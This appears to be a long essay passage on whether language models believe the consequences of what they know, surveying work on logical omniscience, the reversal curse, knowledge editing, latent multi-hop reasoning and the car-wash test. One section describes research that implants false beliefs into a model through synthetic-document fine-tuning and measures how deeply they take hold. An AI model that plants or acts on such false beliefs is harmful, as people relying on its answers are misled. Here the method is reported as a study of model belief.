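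A further difficulty in long conversations is whether a model can keep to an unstated goal over many turns, which *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* calls implicit consistency. In a guessing game, for example, a model might not pick an animal at the start, and just make each answer fit the ones before it. If a player then asked which animal it had been thinking of all along, there would be no such animal.

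## If a model holds a fact, does it also hold what follows from it?

Whether a model will combine two beliefs, as the Lyon inference requires, is a question about closure, which we can write like this:

If B(p₁), …, B(pₙ), and p₁, …, pₙ together entail q, then B(q)

Nobody's beliefs satisfy this for every q. It is hard to say which consequences a believer does hold, and philosophers and logicians had proposed several answers before anyone could test them on a language model.

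### Logical omniscience

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka founded the modern logic of belief with *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In the standard version of this logic, someone believes that p if p is true in every possible world consistent with their beliefs. Suppose a traveller believes that her flight lands in Lyon and that Lyon is in France. The flight lands in France in every world consistent with those beliefs, so on this definition she also believes that it lands in France.

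The same argument works for any consequence, however remote, so it implies that the traveller believes every logical truth and every theorem that follows from axioms she accepts. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Hintikka answered that his rules describe which positions a person can defend. Someone who accepts the axioms and denies a theorem holds a position that logic alone can refute, even if she has never seen the proof. That seems true, but it describes her commitments rather than what she will say or do.

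In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), the computer scientist Hector Levesque separated explicit belief, which he wrote as B, from implicit belief, which he wrote as L. His implicit beliefs include everything that follows from the explicit ones. This is much broader than the sense used so far, in which an implicit belief must follow readily. L works like Hintikka's belief. For B, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations, which can leave a claim undecided or make it both true and false.

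Let p be "the flight lands in Lyon" and q "the flight lands in France". The traveller believes p and "not-p or q", which is one way to write "if p, then q". Suppose a situation makes p both true and false but doesn't make q true. It makes "not-p or q" true because it makes not-p true. If the traveller's explicit beliefs don't rule out this situation, she has B(p) and B(not-p or q) without B(q). She still has L(q), because no possible world makes p both true and false.

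This avoids omniscience, but it describes the traveller oddly. It implies that she leaves open that her flight both will and won't land in Lyon, when she may simply not have thought about which country she is flying to. Levesque's believers are also perfect at some inferences. If they explicitly believe two claims, they always believe the conjunction, and if they believe p, they believe "p or r" for every r.

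Dennett's test of quick derivation also avoids implying omniscience, but only if the derivations start from explicit beliefs. If every one-step consequence of *any* belief were also a belief, the consequences of those consequences would be too, and eventually so would the four-hundredth step of the proof.

Robert Audi thought that even quickly derived consequences often aren't beliefs yet. In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), he distinguished a dispositional belief, which a person holds without currently thinking about it, from a disposition to form a belief. Most adults already believe that Paris is the capital of France, and they retrieve that belief when someone asks. Most have probably never considered whether Lyon has fewer than 90 million inhabitants. They would agree at once that it does, but on Audi's view they may be forming the belief at that moment.

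A person can be disposed to believe something without believing it. Someone sitting with her back to a window is disposed to believe that it is raining, since she would believe it if she turned round, but she doesn't believe it yet. Dennett can reply that she needs new evidence, while the person thinking about Lyon doesn't. The disagreement is about cases in which a believer already has all the information and only needs to use it, and most experiments on language models are about such cases.

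### Why a rational believer may reject a conjunction

Some failures of closure aren't failures of reasoning at all. Suppose a guidebook writer has checked the opening hours of twenty museums in Lyon. She is 95% confident of each, and the chances of a mistake are independent. Her confidence that all twenty are right should then be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So she should believe each entry and also believe that the book probably contains an error. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson called this the paradox of the preface, after authors who stand by everything in a book but apologise in the preface for its mistakes. If belief requires only high confidence, her beliefs are logically inconsistent, although her probabilities are coherent. To be 95% confident of all twenty entries together, she would need to be about 99.7% confident of each. Levesque's logic gets this case wrong because it doesn't let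 her believe each entry without also believing that all of them are correct.

A single claim can't cause this problem. If p entails q, then q is at least as probable as p. When several premises entail q, doubts about them can add up:

1 − P(q) ≤ (1 − P(p₁)) + … + (1 − P(pₙ))

For twenty premises held at 0.95, the right-hand side is 1, so the rule sets no minimum confidence in the conclusion. A model that affirms every line of a long itinerary but adds that it probably contains an error therefore hasn't contradicted itself in any worrying way. But a rational traveller who is 95% sure that her flight lands in Lyon and 99.9% sure that Lyon is in France will be at least 94.9% sure that it lands in France.

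### Divided belief

David Lewis gave a well-known example of a failure that does involve a mistake. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalls that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One contained the street's direction, another contained the railway's, and both contained the claim that the two were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

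In this picture, each fragment can be closed under logic while the whole isn't. If one fragment contains p and another contains "if p, then q", neither has to contain q.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022). Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but agree immediately that "dreamt" is one. Elga and Rayo would describe such a person by listing what information is available to them for which purposes. The information that "dreamt" ends in "mt" is available for checking the word but not for finding it. Once the list is complete, there may be no further question about what the person "really" believes.

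This fits language models well, because researchers can ask the same model for the same fact in different ways. The reader of the Lyon sentence needs "France" to be available to the model when it writes a packing list, not just when it answers questions about Lyon.

### The reversal curse

If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often failed to make this simple inference.

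They invented celebrities, so that no model could have read about them before, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. In some sentences the name came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…"), and in others the description did. Each set contained 30 facts with 30 paraphrases of each. They then asked questions in both directions:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
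|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Using other model sizes, another model family or a much larger dataset didn't help, and neither did including other facts that appeared in both orders.

Berglund and colleagues also tested models on facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they asked about. Given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. They call this evidence tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data and its developers may have trained it not to reveal personal information. But base models without such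 training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The result looks less strange when compared with the example of the word ending in "mt". Many film fans who know the name of Tom Cruise's mother would hesitate if someone mentioned her out of context. To show that the model lacked the belief altogether, a researcher would also want to ask it whether Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, so that both names appear in the question. The results for the invented celebrities are harder to explain this way, because people who had learned only 30 facts, each in 30 versions, would surely get some of them right in reverse.

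The models could make the inference when the fact was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 reverses such statements well. The problem is therefore in what the models store when they are trained on a sentence, not in a failure to understand that if A is B, then B is A.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that the reversal curse would persist even in models trained on the entire internet, because most facts are rare and rare facts seldom appear in both orders. They propose training on each text both forwards and backwards. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

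But a model that answers in both directions may not have inferred one from the other. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models trained with objectives that reduce the reversal curse. These models succeeded only if training had explicitly required them to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Their internal states suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, these objectives give a model a second belief instead of enabling it to infer the second from the first, and success on one reversed question would then be less reason to expect success on others.

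Some swaps, however, are not fair tests. "Lyon is a city" doesn't imply "A city is Lyon", for example. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task by pairs of relations, such as "is the mother of" and "is the child of", and warns that other swaps may reward a model for reversing statements that shouldn't be reversed.

### When researchers edit a fact

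Someone who becomes convinced that Rome is now in France will also conclude that the Colosseum is in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, used this idea to test knowledge editing, a family of methods for changing single facts in a model. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether the model repeated the new fact and left unrelated facts unchanged.

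The RippleEdits benchmark has 5,000 edits and six kinds of follow-up question. For example, one edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then say that Prince is Nicholas's brother. It should be able to name the professions of Prince's siblings and, because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the siblings of the label's founder. It should give the same answers when a question calls him "Prince Roger Nelson". It should also still list Tyka as his sister and name the same mother as before the edit.

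Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact but often failed to change what followed from it. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more errors. The best scores came from leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the prompt.

Later editing methods have improved on some of these questions and hardly at all on others. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces a method of the same name, reports these scores for 100 edits to popular subjects:

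| Follow-up question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences, such as Nicholas's brother | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| The new fact plus a fact about its object, such as the siblings' professions | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| The new fact plus a fact leading to its subject, such as the founder's siblings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same question under another name | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Old answers that are still correct | 7% | 100% | 100% |
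| Other facts that shouldn't change | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The way these methods work probably explains the zeros. AlphaEdit, for example, treats part of the network as a lookup table. It finds the model's internal representation of the subject at the end of the subject's name and links it to the new answer. A question about "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't name Prince, so the model may not produce that representation where the edit takes effect.

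Some of the scores may be too high, since *PropMEND* (2025) points out that a model can answer some RippleEdits questions by copying from the edited fact. Others may be too low. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, and the model still says that Alice's mother is Rose. *ChainEdit* counts this as an inconsistency because it assumes that a person's mother is their father's spouse. But that isn't always true, and a sensible person who learned that Alice had a different father might well keep the belief about her mother and conclude that her parents weren't married.

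Even when beliefs really do contradict each other, logic doesn't determine which one to give up. Coherence may require only that the believer change something, as Hofweber and colleagues note. If someone told us that Rome was in France, we could conclude that the Colosseum was in France, that the border had moved, or that the speaker was confused.

There is also a more basic reason not to infer too much from failed edits. If a surgeon altered one memory by changing a few connections in a patient's brain, we wouldn't be surprised if the patient's other beliefs didn't change to match. We would learn something about the surgery, but little about whether the patient draws conclusions from what she learns in the normal way.

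### How deeply do models believe implanted facts?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this kind of editing with two other ways of giving a model a false belief. To find out whether a model can really believe what researchers put into it, they proposed measuring "belief depth" by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim under scrutiny, and whether it represents the claim internally as it represents things it already took to be true.

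They used 24 false facts in four groups:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Recent events that contradict the training data but are easy to imagine, such as a golfer turning down a move in 2022 that he in fact made.
- Subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
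- Egregious errors, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. This settled some of the questions that a bare fact leaves open, such as whether the year is still the same length if gravity follows an inverse cube law.

They then tried to implant each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The first was prompting. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, with the description split into single-sentence edits. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

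**Do the models use the fact?** One false fact was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the models for smart oven code, safety advice for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The requests didn't state the false temperature, but believing it should change the answers. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

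Prompted and fine-tuned models mostly gave answers that fitted the false fact, except in the practical tasks involving egregiously false facts. The false fact sometimes affected answers on quite remote topics. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The edited models mostly answered as if nothing had changed.

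The researchers tested whether the models kept a false fact under pressure. They told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the error in a text containing the false fact, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up. One had said that Kansas voters passed an amendment on abortion in 2022, but when asked to find the error, it replied that 59% of them had rejected it. The fine-tuned model kept to the false result and gave further details to defend it.

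Extra reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, which can write out long chains of reasoning, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. It rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning. When its reasoning included both temperatures for cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F.

When the conversation included a full account of the true facts, the fine-tuned models' answers changed substantially, and much more than when the models were told to doubt themselves. The change was largest when a model working as an agent came across the account on the web. This supports calling the implanted states beliefs, because a believer should respond more to evidence than to an instruction to doubt itself.

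**Do models represent implanted falsehoods as true?** Probes trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the falsehoods were implanted by prompting or fine-tuning. In a stricter test, the researchers searched for any internal direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, including true facts implanted in the same way. This exposed most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events set after the training data ended and three of the five conceivable ones set before then. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. Their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

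A fact's plausibility made a big difference throughout. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before fine-tuning predicted fairly well how deeply it would believe that answer afterward.

The experiment shows that the same model can accept many consequences of a false fact it learned from documents and almost none of one that researchers edited in. So the failures on RippleEdits don't show that models can't hold what follows from a fact. But *Believe It or Not* doesn't quite show that the fine-tuned models *inferred* the consequences, because some of the 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F may well have discussed how quickly ovens wear out. Using more varied documents hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers about indirect consequences. The researchers think variety forces the model to integrate the fact with the rest of what it knows, but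 varied documents could also state more of the consequences outright.

Fine-tuning also made the models more likely to bring up the implanted topic, even when a question was only distantly related to it. The researchers took precautions that reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. One model, trained to believe that traders unconsciously follow the Fibonacci sequence, cited the invented research behind that claim when asked to estimate tuition revenue from courses that combine psychology and finance. Its answer fits the false fact, but this may show that the model was primed to mention the fact more than that it had worked anything out from it.

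One result looks very much like Lewis's railway. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, then correctly identified the law as false when researchers asked it to criticise a text. The model could use the information that the law was false for criticising but not for calculating. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* concludes that models in general have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. That seems right for the law of gravity but less so for cakes, where nearly all the tendencies were consistent with each other.

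*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a narrower effect. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not its behaviour in later tasks. The results may not conflict, because these documents bear on what is good or bad as well as on plain facts like an oven temperature. An oven program needs a temperature, but a model's sentiment about factory farming can worsen without changing the recipes it writes.

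The model that wrote the Lyon sentence resembles the prompted models, because the flight appears only in its context window. The prompted models applied the facts they were given almost as widely as the fine-tuned models did, which is encouraging. They had trouble keeping facts that contradicted their training, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) finds that this weakness persists even when researchers train a model to accept facts from its prompt. A real booking contradicts nothing the model learned in training, so this weakness shouldn't matter much in the Lyon case.

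### Combining two facts without writing anything down

A cleaner test of inference is a two-hop question, whose answer depends on two facts that the model knows separately. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. To infer the answer, a model has to find the year and then the country, but it might instead answer "the United States" because that phrase often appears near her name. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

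Models usually find such questions easy when they can write out their reasoning, because they can write down the year and then look up the Olympics. Without this step, they have to find both facts while producing a single token. A network processes each token through a fixed series of layers, so if it finds the year in a late layer, it may have no suitable layers left to look up the Olympics. Writing the year down solves this because the year becomes part of the input, and the network can start again from the first layer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies that fit this explanation, in which models retrieved the connecting fact correctly but their higher layers often didn't use it.

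*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes the most controlled version of the test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which ruled out shortcuts from earlier training. The models could combine two invented facts if they wrote out their reasoning, but failed if they had to answer immediately. They could answer correctly without written reasoning when one fact was invented and they already knew the other.

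This is relevant to the Lyon sentence because its reader also draws an inference by combining a new fact (the flight) with an old one (the city). It also suggests that whether a model draws a conclusion depends on how it learned the premises and how hard the inference is.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested newer models on facts they had learned in ordinary training. His post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), uses questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer at once:

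| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Newer models clearly tend to score higher, although Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because users can't turn its reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

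Gemini's score of 60% may understate how often it combined facts it knew, because it may not have known both facts for every question. If it knew each fact with a probability of 0.9, it would know both about 81% of the time, and could score no higher than that however well it reasoned. Greenblatt's questions are also much harder than the Lyon one. He left out steps that a model could take almost by recognition, such as from "the 17th US president" to Andrew Johnson, and the step from Lyon to France is probably one of these.

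Greenblatt also found that irrelevant text helped. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's score on two-fact questions from 46% to 60%, and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. This is presumably because the network does some computation at every token, so more tokens allow more computation.

Models do better still when the prompt contains all the facts. Opus 4.5 made every two-step and three-step connection correctly when the prompt included the relevant tables and repeated both the tables and the question. Smaller models can fail even with the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a question of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for a birth year. Guessing would score 33.3%.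 The best models reached about 50%, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that a model can also lose the ability to combine facts. The researchers trained small networks on artificial facts and tested them on two-hop questions whose connecting fact had never appeared in a two-hop training example. Ordinary networks answered almost none of them. A new design answered them almost perfectly when trained only to produce answers. When it was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell, though it could still recall both facts during the decline.

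We can't assume that large models go through the same decline. But the result is a clear case of a system that has both p and "if p, then q" but gradually stops producing q. Asking for the two facts separately wouldn't reveal this.

### Did the model believe it before working it out?

Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Suppose a model can't name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death when it has to answer immediately, but can after writing two lines of reasoning. Did it believe the element was radon before it wrote anything?

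Someone who follows Dennett can say yes. The model had both facts, needed no new evidence, and derived the conclusion in only two lines. People often can't answer such questions instantly either, and we don't usually require a belief to be available within a fraction of a second. Greenblatt's result with the numbers from 1 to 300 supports this answer. If adding irrelevant text lets a model succeed where it had failed, because it has more room to compute, it can't have got the conclusion from the text. Treating the written lines as something outside the believer is also somewhat arbitrary, since they are part of how a model that always reasons before it replies normally thinks.

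Audi's distinction supports the opposite answer, that the model was disposed to form the belief about radon and formed it while writing. Until then, the conclusion had not influenced anything else the model produced, and such influence is a large part of what beliefs are for. The reasoning a model writes can also change which belief it reaches, as Smolin and Wilder's repeated runs on the same case showed. If a model concludes that "the 40-minute connection is long enough" in six runs out of ten and concludes the opposite in the other four, it seems wrong to say that it believed either beforehand.

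That last argument doesn't apply to radon, because a model that holds both facts will name the same element nearly every time. So the case for an earlier belief is strongest where the reasoning is short, adds no information and almost always reaches the same conclusion. Even then, the two sides would expect the model to write the same things, and would disagree only about whether to call its earlier state a belief.

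The right conclusion depends on what the reader wants to know. If she is about to ask the model which country her flight lands in, it doesn't matter much whether the model already believes the answer or will work it out when she asks. But if she wants to rely on the itinerary as it stands, it matters, because only conclusions the model had drawn by the time it wrote a line could have helped make that line correct. A model that reasons before writing will probably consider the country if she has asked about visas or money. If she asked only for a list of sights, it may not have done so, and may recommend a plug adapter that doesn't fit French sockets.

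## Can one assume that a model knows what everyone knows?

A model that recommends the wrong plug adapter for France may have failed to combine two facts, or it may not know what French sockets look like. If a friend who grew up in France made that mistake, we would assume she had been careless, because she must know what the sockets look like. The shared-knowledge assumption lets us credit people with thousands of facts like this one. Whether we can extend it to models depends on why it works for people.

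### Where shared knowledge comes from

People share much of their everyday knowledge because they acquire it in similar ways. Their bodies are alike, so nearly everyone has discovered that a full suitcase is hard to carry upstairs. Their surroundings are alike too, so they learn how doors, rain and money work. People who grew up in the same country also attended similar schools and followed similar news. Ann, in Clark and Marshall's example, relies on this common upbringing when she expects an educated American to have heard of George Washington.

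A model's training text is a good substitute for an upbringing. Textbooks, encyclopedias and newspapers contain most of what schools teach, and a model is trained on far more of them than any pupil reads. A great many documents mention, for example, that Lyon is in France.

Text is probably a poor substitute for a body and surroundings, because writers tend to leave out what their readers already know, as they should under Grice's maxims. Few people have had a reason to write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there. A model can still pick up such facts indirectly, for example from stories in which someone sits in the car while it is being washed.

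People also learn things in a certain order. Nobody becomes a pharmacist without first learning to count change, so knowing about drug interactions is excellent evidence that a person can count change. Training on text doesn't impose this order. Readers who assume that it does can make two opposite mistakes:

- They over-credit a model if they expect it to apply an everyday fact and it doesn't.
- They under-credit a model if an everyday mistake convinces them that it lacks specialist knowledge which it has.

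Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker is an expert on drug interactions, and then hears the speaker get an everyday question wrong. If 1% of human experts and 5% of other people would get that question wrong, the probability that the speaker is an expert falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.17

But if models get the question wrong 20% of the time whether or not they know about drug interactions, a mistake is no evidence of whether a model knows about them, and the probability that it does should stay at 50%. A reader who applies the human figures will dismiss the model for no good reason.

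### How people extrapolate from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this kind of extrapolation a name, the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

This is how likely a person thinks it is that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing its answer to another question, x′. Subtracting the person's earlier estimate, b(x | f), gives the effect of seeing the answer to x′.

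To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, literature and mathematics.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a sitcom, for example, is unlikely to change anyone's view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. BERT predicted people's reactions to new pairs fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. It predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than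 after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether eight models performed as people would expect. With y as 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, the score for each question was

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

A higher α puts more weight on the questions the model gets wrong. An α of 1 suits someone who will rely on the model whenever they are more than 50% sure of it, and an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. On scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, GPT-4 did best for the first kind of user, with 0.569, and worst for the second, with 0.379.

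A more capable model can therefore serve a cautious user worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the second model solve a hard multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks the same number of questions about each, a third of its answers will be wrong. A user who trusts the first model only with arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

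The evidence that this happened with GPT-4 is weak. In the 99% condition, the best of the eight models scored only 0.392, and the expectations were BERT's estimates of what people would think. But the survey included real failures of this kind. After people saw Llama 2 70B answer an economics question about consumer spending, they became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong.

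Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people make such mistakes because they expect questions that are hard for humans to be hard for a model too, which they call human projection. They tested this with 414 questions from school mathematics tests. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right and people got 67% right, but how hard a question was for people didn't predict whether ChatGPT would get it right. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that were harder for humans, though their confidence in it fell only about half as steeply as their confidence in other people did. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy question than after a hard one.

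In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a question to a person or to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard questions. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still wanted to use it for both. A second group saw the AI presented as a "black box", without a name or a typing effect, and only 15% of them made this mistake. Projection seems to depend partly on how human the AI appears.

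Dreyfuss and Raux also found that people underestimated a chatbot, in a field experiment with one that gives parenting advice. Its answers were mostly very useful, but the researchers showed current and expecting parents useless ones. Some reflected a misunderstanding of the question that a person might have, such as explaining where to fit a baby's car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others reflected a stranger misunderstanding, such as recommending baby food. Parents who saw the stranger kind lost more trust in the chatbot. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of parents who saw the more understandable mistakes.

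These experiments used older models, and people may have become better at predicting newer ones. However, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People also seem to expect models to share human preferences, not only to find the same tasks difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, and on average their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

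A model's wording also affects how much knowledge people credit it with. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares three models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The models' confidence was generally a better guide to which answers were right. The gap narrowed when the researchers matched the type of explanation people saw to the model's confidence. Part of people's error therefore comes from explanations that don't show the model's confidence, and readers can't correct that part by thinking harder about machines.

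### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted a question about whether it is better to walk or drive to get his car washed if the car wash is only 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), he had put it to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and the answer from all four was to walk.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich repeated the test for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models. Only five of the 53 models answered correctly every time, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among those that failed. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later polled 35 models, of which 22 answered that one should walk and 12 that one should drive. GPT-5.4 Mini explained that getting into the car and parking it would take longer than walking.

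These models may know that a car must be at the car wash even when they don't use that fact in their answers. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 does know it, and that the surrounding text affects whether it uses it. Given a short set of instructions on how to reason, the model recommended driving in all 100 attempts, and each time it mentioned that the car had to be there. With the same instructions inside a longer prompt, it recommended driving in 6 of 20 attempts, and inside a second longer prompt it never did.

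Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a larger test, SaliTrap, from 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, refusing for the right reason 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight models were below 30%. The researchers selected requests that had fooled a strong model, so these figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

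Sometimes a model pointed out the problem and then helped with the impossible plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact without mentioning the plan. The models answered correctly over 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that models generally have the knowledge and fail to use it. This is plausible, since it would be surprising if Claude didn't know that water runs through holes. But the follow-up included only cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, and these were less than a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's failures. In some of the other cases, the model might not have known the relevant fact.

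### When the right answer is also misleading

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may just prefer driving, without having considered where the car is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, test for this by changing the question so that the car's location no longer matters. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home. A model that has taken the car into account will now recommend walking, while one that just prefers driving won't.

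Li and colleagues first studied seven open-weight models, whose exact probabilities they could read. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. Every model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, even though the distance to the car wash should make no difference, because the car has to be there. The car wash only shifted the preference somewhat towards driving. Six models switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

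They then wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios for ten models. The two versions of each scenario differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, that reverses what people think is the best thing to do. This table shows how often some of the models chose the action that the everyday fact calls for:

| | When the fact applies | When it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
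| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

A model that ignored the fact would have a difference of 0, even if it always chose the cautious option and so got every question in the first column right. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a fact that applied, but it acted on facts that didn't apply almost twice as often as people did. (The figures for people are somewhat flattering, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which their human raters agreed.)

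This also casts doubt on the easy remedy of telling a model to check first whether a request is feasible. Wu and colleagues found that this instruction greatly improved a model's score on SaliTrap, but every request there is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. When Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models with their paired scenarios, a prompt helped in only one of the twelve prompt-model combinations.

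Capable models from the first half of 2026 could therefore answer this kind of question correctly, but not reliably. Models were still most often wrong on questions like the original, in which some object has to be at the destination. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these tests date from April 2026, and their successors may do better. A famous question is also a poor test of later models, because developers may have trained them on it.

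A model can have access to an everyday fact when someone asks about it but not when it writes a packing list, much like people with Elga and Rayo's word ending in "mt". Numbers seem to make the problem worse. In SaliTrap, models failed more often when requests included more numbers, and an itinerary contains many times, prices and distances.

### Knowing what the other person knows

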